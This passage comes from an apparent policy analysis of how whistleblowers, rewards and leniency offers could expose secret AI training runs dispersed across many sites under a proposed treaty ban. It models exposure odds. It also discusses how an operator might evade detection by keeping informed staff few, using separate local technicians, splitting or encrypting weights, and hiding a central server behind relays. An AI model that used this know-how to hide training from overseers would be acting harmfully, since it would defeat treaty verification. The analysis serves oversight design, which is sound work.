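| 4,706 | 14,118 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 6% |

Self-reporting is least likely to expose the smallest violations. The two-node run breaks the MIRI draft's ban, but even at $q$ = 1% it has only about a 7% chance of being exposed in the 15 months it needs. The 34-node run has an 87% chance over its 740 days. Three people per node may also be too high an estimate for the two-node run, since one rich owner with some technical skill could install and run both nodes.

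Better algorithms make the problem worse, because they reduce the number of people a training run needs as well as the number of chips. After two years of 50% annual improvement, fewer than seven nodes could train a model that now takes 34. At $q$ = 1%, the yearly chance of exposure would fall from 64% to less than 19%.

Rahman expects whistleblowers to push evaders toward shorter runs, because the risk accumulates over time, but also notes that a shorter run needs more sites. The risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, and in this example a run that takes half as long needs at least twice as many nodes. Shortening the run therefore does not reduce the risk from informants and may increase it.

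### Whether evasion takes tens of thousands of sites

MIRI's argument that technicians would expose a dispersed run assumes tens of thousands of nodes, whereas the runs in Rahman's simulation have between 2 and 4,706. The argument is strong for the largest of these runs if $q$ is at least 0.1%, but weak for the 34-node run. An operator who badly wants the model might also accept a 10% chance of exposure per year.

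Rahman makes a more careful version of the argument. A small team in one secure building could carry out a centralized run, but a run with hundreds or thousands of nodes needs a large workforce to buy, install and repair the hardware, and any of those workers could report it. In this view, the risk of exposure grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

But the workforce may grow much more slowly than that, because one technician can look after many sites. Rahman cites Meta's experience with Llama 3.1-405B, which had one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate a node with 16 chips fails about once every 130 days, and a 34-node run has a failure every four days. One or two technicians could handle this if the sites were close enough together. In the largest simulated run, a failure would occur every

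$$\frac{50{,}000}{4706 \times 16} \approx 0.66 \text{ hours},$$

or about 36 times a day. If each technician could visit two sites a day, 18 would have to be on duty.

Installation would take more people. If two workers can set up one node in a day, installing 4,706 nodes would take about 9,400 person-days, or half a year for 75 people. These are rough guesses, and equipment probably fails more often in rented basements than in Meta's data centers. But if they are roughly right, an operator could manage with one or two hundred informed people instead of 14,000. With 100 people and $q$ = 0.1%, the chance of exposure is about 10% a year instead of a near certainty.

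A small crew is a risk for the operator, though, because technicians who travel between 30 identical racks in 30 rented rooms can easily work out that the racks belong together, and each of them could report every address. Hiring a different local technician for each site involves more people, but each could report only one rack and may never become suspicious.

### Staff of a single owner

In a single-owner run, the most likely informants are the operator's employees. Engineers are the hardest to deceive because they have to monitor the model's progress and fix software problems. Buyers and accountants know how many chips the company owns but might believe a false explanation of what the chips are for.

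Leniency programs work against cartels by setting independent firms against each other, so they are of little use against a training run owned by one firm. That firm could turn itself in, but since it wants the model, it would probably do so only if it expected inspectors to arrive soon. Individual employees could still compete for immunity if the law offered it to them.

Inspectors might already know some of the likely informants. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked in restricted fields and monitor their employment. If a well-known researcher took an unexplained job, officials might interview them. But several groups have published methods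 and software for dispersed training, so an operator may be able to manage with competent engineers whom officials aren't monitoring.

Scher and colleagues hope that people inside a secret project will report it because they fear superintelligence themselves. There is some evidence that AI researchers will take personal risks over such concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

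So $q$ may be higher among AI researchers than among managers of a cement cartel. But the signatories were criticizing well-known companies, not confessing to a crime, and the operator of a secret run would avoid hiring anyone who had made such criticisms.

### Owners who rent out their machines

A run on rented servers may have the fewest informed participants. The cloud companies' technicians install and repair the servers without knowing what the customer is computing, so the operator might need only a handful of people. With five people, the chance of exposure at $q$ = 1% is about 5% a year, whether the operator rents 20 servers or 200.

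The owners can still report a suspicion. Each has the customer's name, payment records and data on where the customer sends its traffic. These records could give investigators a place to start, though they wouldn't prove that anyone had trained a prohibited model. An owner that reported a customer would lose little except its reputation for keeping customers' business private.

The difficult case is an owner who realizes after several months that the run is illegal. Suppose the law punishes everyone who supplied compute to an illegal run, whether or not they knew. An owner who reports is then certain to face the penalty $F$, while one who keeps quiet faces it only with probability $r$, the chance that somebody else exposes the run. Silence is the better choice, so the law gives an innocent company a reason to help hide the run.

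### Partners

A partner run is the closest match to a cartel. Each firm has to fear that the other partners will report the run, or that those partners' employees will do so without asking their employer, so the risk is greater than if only the partners could report it.

Suppose there are ten partners with five informed employees each. From the point of view of one partner, 45 outsiders could expose it. At $q$ = 1%, the chance that at least one does so within a year is

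$$r = 1 - 0.99^{45} \approx 36\%.$$

By the condition $r < V/(V+F)$, a partner should stay silent only if what it still expects to gain, $V$, is more than about 0.57 times the penalty, $F$. A partner that only hopes to profit from the model might therefore report the run, but one that considers the model vital to its future probably wouldn't.

Leniency could also backfire in a way it can't in a cartel, because each partner may end up with a complete copy of the model. A partner could wait until training was almost finished, hide a copy and then report the others. It would get immunity, and its competitors would lose their chips. A badly designed program might therefore have little effect until the model existed, and then help one conspirator keep it.

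### Strangers

Organizers can't hide an open run, since an inspector can join it like anyone else. In a run organized like Covenant-72B, the inspector would receive a complete copy of the model and could download the other participants' updates. The main expense would be eight suitable chips. Even if the organizers had lied about the run's purpose, the inspector could test what the model could do.

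Exposure alone might not stop a run, however. The contributors may be anonymous and live in countries that haven't joined the treaty, and anyone with a saved copy of the model can start again. The authorities would do better to target the services that the participants share. Covenant-72B relied on storage at Cloudflare, INTELLECT-2 on a central program that invited each machine, and Pluralis-8B on a central service that checked newcomers. Shutting down these services would have interrupted the runs, although a determined group could eventually replace the services.

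Informants would still be useful because they could identify the people behind the pseudonyms, especially those who operate the shared services. A contributor who joined through a website probably couldn't do this, but someone from the small group of enthusiasts who appear in several runs might.

### What one informant could hand over

In plain DiLoCo, every node holds a copy of the whole model, so an informant with access to one node could give investigators the weights. This is an inference from how the method works, since there is no known hidden run to test it on. The model in the simulated 34-node run has 160 billion weights, which take up 320 GB at 16 bits each and would fit on a portable drive.

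The weights would show how capable the model is, but they would not quite prove that the run broke the ban. Investigators could count the weights to find $N$ in $C = 6ND$, but the node's log would cover only its own share of the tokens, $D$. A single node performs about $8.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 740 days, which is less than the $10^{24}$ at which the ban begins. After about nine days of training, its log could prove that the operator had passed the lower threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP without reporting the run. To prove the larger violation, investigators would have to show that other nodes were involved.

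The exchanged updates could help an informant show that other nodes are involved. If the averaged update a node receives differs from the one it sent, at least one other node must have contributed. In a design like Covenant-72B's, where each node downloads every other node's updates, an informant could count the participants and perhaps trace where the data came from. If a central server does the averaging, a node may have contact only with that server. This protects the other sites but makes the server an especially valuable target for investigators, though the operator can use relays to hide the server's address.

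Splitting the model by layers limits what an informant can take. In the two largest simulated runs, each replica occupies two nodes, so a technician at one node could copy only half of the weights. Investigators couldn't get answers from half a model, but they could estimate the whole model's size from its structure. A second informant at the other node could supply the rest. If the operator splits the model into more parts, investigators need more informants to reassemble it, but the run becomes less efficient.

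An operator can also encrypt the weights on disk so that a technician who removes a drive can't read them. But the chips need the decrypted weights to compute, so some of the operator's staff must be able to access them.

People without access to the model could provide evidence too. A technician may have addresses, keys and photographs, and a buyer may have invoices, serial numbers and the names of shell companies. A single address is enough for a search. A driver who doesn't know about the training run can still be a valuable witness once investigators know what to ask, but is unlikely to come forward first.

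### Whom an informant could tell

The MIRI draft protects people who in good faith give credible information about violations. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and officials, and also relatives and close associates whom the disclosure puts at risk. Governments would have to prevent retaliation by dismissal, blacklisting, violence or legal action, and couldn't enforce agreements that forbid such disclosures. The coalition's technical body would run confidential reporting channels that also accept anonymous reports. Member states would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and arrange safe travel.

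MIRI describes this as "incentives and safe harbor", but the draft offers much more protection than incentive. Scher and colleagues mention in their commentary that states could pay whistleblowers, but warn that this might look like paying people to betray their own countries. It's unclear how much the draft protects someone who took part in the run. It forbids criminal charges as retaliation, but a prosecutor could argue that charging someone for a year of illegal training is not retaliation for reporting it. Since the protections cover only individuals, a company that wanted to leave a partner run would have no promise of leniency.

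Rahman models a reward program on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. According to the *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an American AI policy research institute, the SEC's program has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade.

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would apply the same idea to illegal exports of AI chips and other controlled goods. An informant could receive 10 to 30% of the fine the government collects, and people who report together would split the award equally. Foreigners would be eligible. People could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but might have to identify themselves to receive the money. The government would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. Information that officials had already asked for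 wouldn't qualify for an award, which gives people a reason to come forward before investigators reach them.

If a similar program covered illegal training and the fine equaled the cost of the hardware, the award would be between $160,000 and $480,000 for exposing the two-node run, and between about $3 million and $9 million for the 34-node run. The incentive would again be weakest for the smallest violations. The House version of the act would weaken it further, because as introduced it paid awards only when the collected fine exceeded $1 million, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary on the tracking site PolicyRisk.

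The award also depends on the fine being paid. A shell company may have no money, and its chips may be its most valuable asset. The Senate's act describes the program as rewarding information that leads to either fines or the forfeiture of property, but its award clause refers only to fines. A program for hidden training runs should probably base awards on the value of confiscated chips as well.

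Anonymity also gives little protection in small projects. If only six people know about a run and inspectors arrive, the operator can probably guess who reported it. The act would entitle a dismissed whistleblower to reinstatement and double back pay, but reinstatement is little use when the company existed only to train an illegal model.

The act had not become law as of the latest available reports. The Senate passed it on May 20, 2026, unanimously according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page, but the full House does not appear to have voted by early December. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that lawmakers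 were trying in November to add three other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027.

Even if the act passes, it will cover hidden training only where smuggled chips are involved. An American employee who reported a secret run on legally purchased chips could claim nothing under it. Rahman recommends a parallel program for unauthorized training runs.

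### Protection for AI whistleblowers today

Whistleblower protections in the United States are patchy. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many employees of AI companies worry about risks that are still legal. A treaty that banned large training runs would partly solve this problem, because the run would be a violation.

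The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid employers to punish people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through in September 2026, but it was still pending in November. An engineer in a single-owner run would probably be covered, but a technician at a cloud company that only rents out servers might not be, depending on what counts as an AI company.

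California's SB 53 also includes whistleblower protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened some safeguards. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower rules to people who report infringements of the Act. That would help an employee who knew that a company was hiding a model from the European Commission, though the infringement would be the failure to notify, not the training itself.

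### When a government is behind the run

Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as high against private evaders and low against states, and their burden on everyone else as very low. The rating against private evaders is high mainly because the programs work with existing chips, unlike location checks, and become more effective as other rules force an evader to use more sites. A memory limit or chip registry that doubles the number of nodes also tends to increase the number of people who could report the run.

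This makes sense for runs with hundreds of sites. The rating looks too generous for runs with two nodes, which don't involve the additional people the argument depends on.

The rating against states is low because an American program has limited jurisdiction abroad. It can't easily reach an engineer in a foreign military facility, and it can't protect that engineer from the local police. A government can also make exposure less likely by choosing people with security clearances, threatening them with treason charges and persuading them that silence is a patriotic duty.

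The MIRI draft is meant to help informants through international reporting channels and asylum. Scher and colleagues point out that the safeguards system for nuclear materials encourages internal reports but doesn't protect informants from their own governments. They also cite American precedents for asylum. A 1949 law allowed the United States to admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Either limit would more than cover a project with a few dozen informed people, if they could get out of the country.

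However, one of the draft's rules could endanger whistleblowers. It requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Another clause requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. The draft doesn't establish which rule takes precedence, so a Chinese or American engineer who reported a project from their own country would be wise to do so anonymously.

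Acting on the report could be difficult too. A challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, fewer than the number of sites in the 34-node run, unless the council agrees to more. If the other government found the evidence convincing, it could still impose sanctions without an inspection, and as a last resort the draft allows sabotage or military strikes against the project.

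### What a leniency offer would need

A private run is a more promising target, especially one with several compute owners. That arrangement most resembles a cartel, but the MIRI draft and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act are least prepared for it because neither offers leniency to companies. An offer of leniency to compute owners would have to distinguish those who knew about the run from those who didn't.

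Owners that supplied machines in good faith should have full immunity, however many of them come forward. The rule could make immunity conditional on reporting within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, after learning what the machines were for. This gives an owner a reason to look into a suspicious customer, or at least removes the reason not to. A company could still deliberately avoid learning anything, so the rule would work better alongside identity checks that force it to ask.

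Among owners that knowingly took part, governments could give immunity only to the first to report, as they do with cartels. The offer should require that owner to surrender every copy of the model, with severe penalties if a hidden copy turns up later. The terms could become less generous as training progresses, to discourage owners from waiting until the model is nearly finished. But an owner that missed the best terms might stay silent, so reporting should always bring some benefit. Investigators could ask the informant to keep its node running for a while so that they could find the other sites and search them all at once.

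A modest reward may be enough for an owner that rents out servers, but a partner that wants the model would need a larger reward. An inexpensive option would be to let the first partner to report the run keep its chips if it registers them, while the others lose theirs. In the 34-node run, the hardware in one node costs about $900,000.

The offer also has to work in several countries. INTELLECT-1 had nodes in five. A partner in a secret run across that many countries wouldn't report it if immunity in one left the partner open to prosecution in the other four. The MIRI draft requires member states to connect their reporting channels, and could also require them to honor each other's grants of immunity. The American act would pay foreign informants, but its protection against dismissal relies on lawsuits in American courts, which may have little power over a foreign employer.

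Rewards will attract some false reports. A company might accuse a competitor to get inspectors into its building, or an evader might send inspectors to the wrong places. With only 20 challenge inspections a year, a few well-prepared lies could use up much of a country's quota. An accusation against a government could have far worse consequences. The Senate's act pays awards only for information submitted under penalty of perjury, lets the government bar people who repeatedly submit reports that aren't credible, and withholds protection from those who knowingly lie.

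A program that rewards people for reporting training runs could also pay more for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a training log or the weights. An accuser could slightly alter a public model and claim it came from a secret run, but investigators could compare its weights with those of known models.
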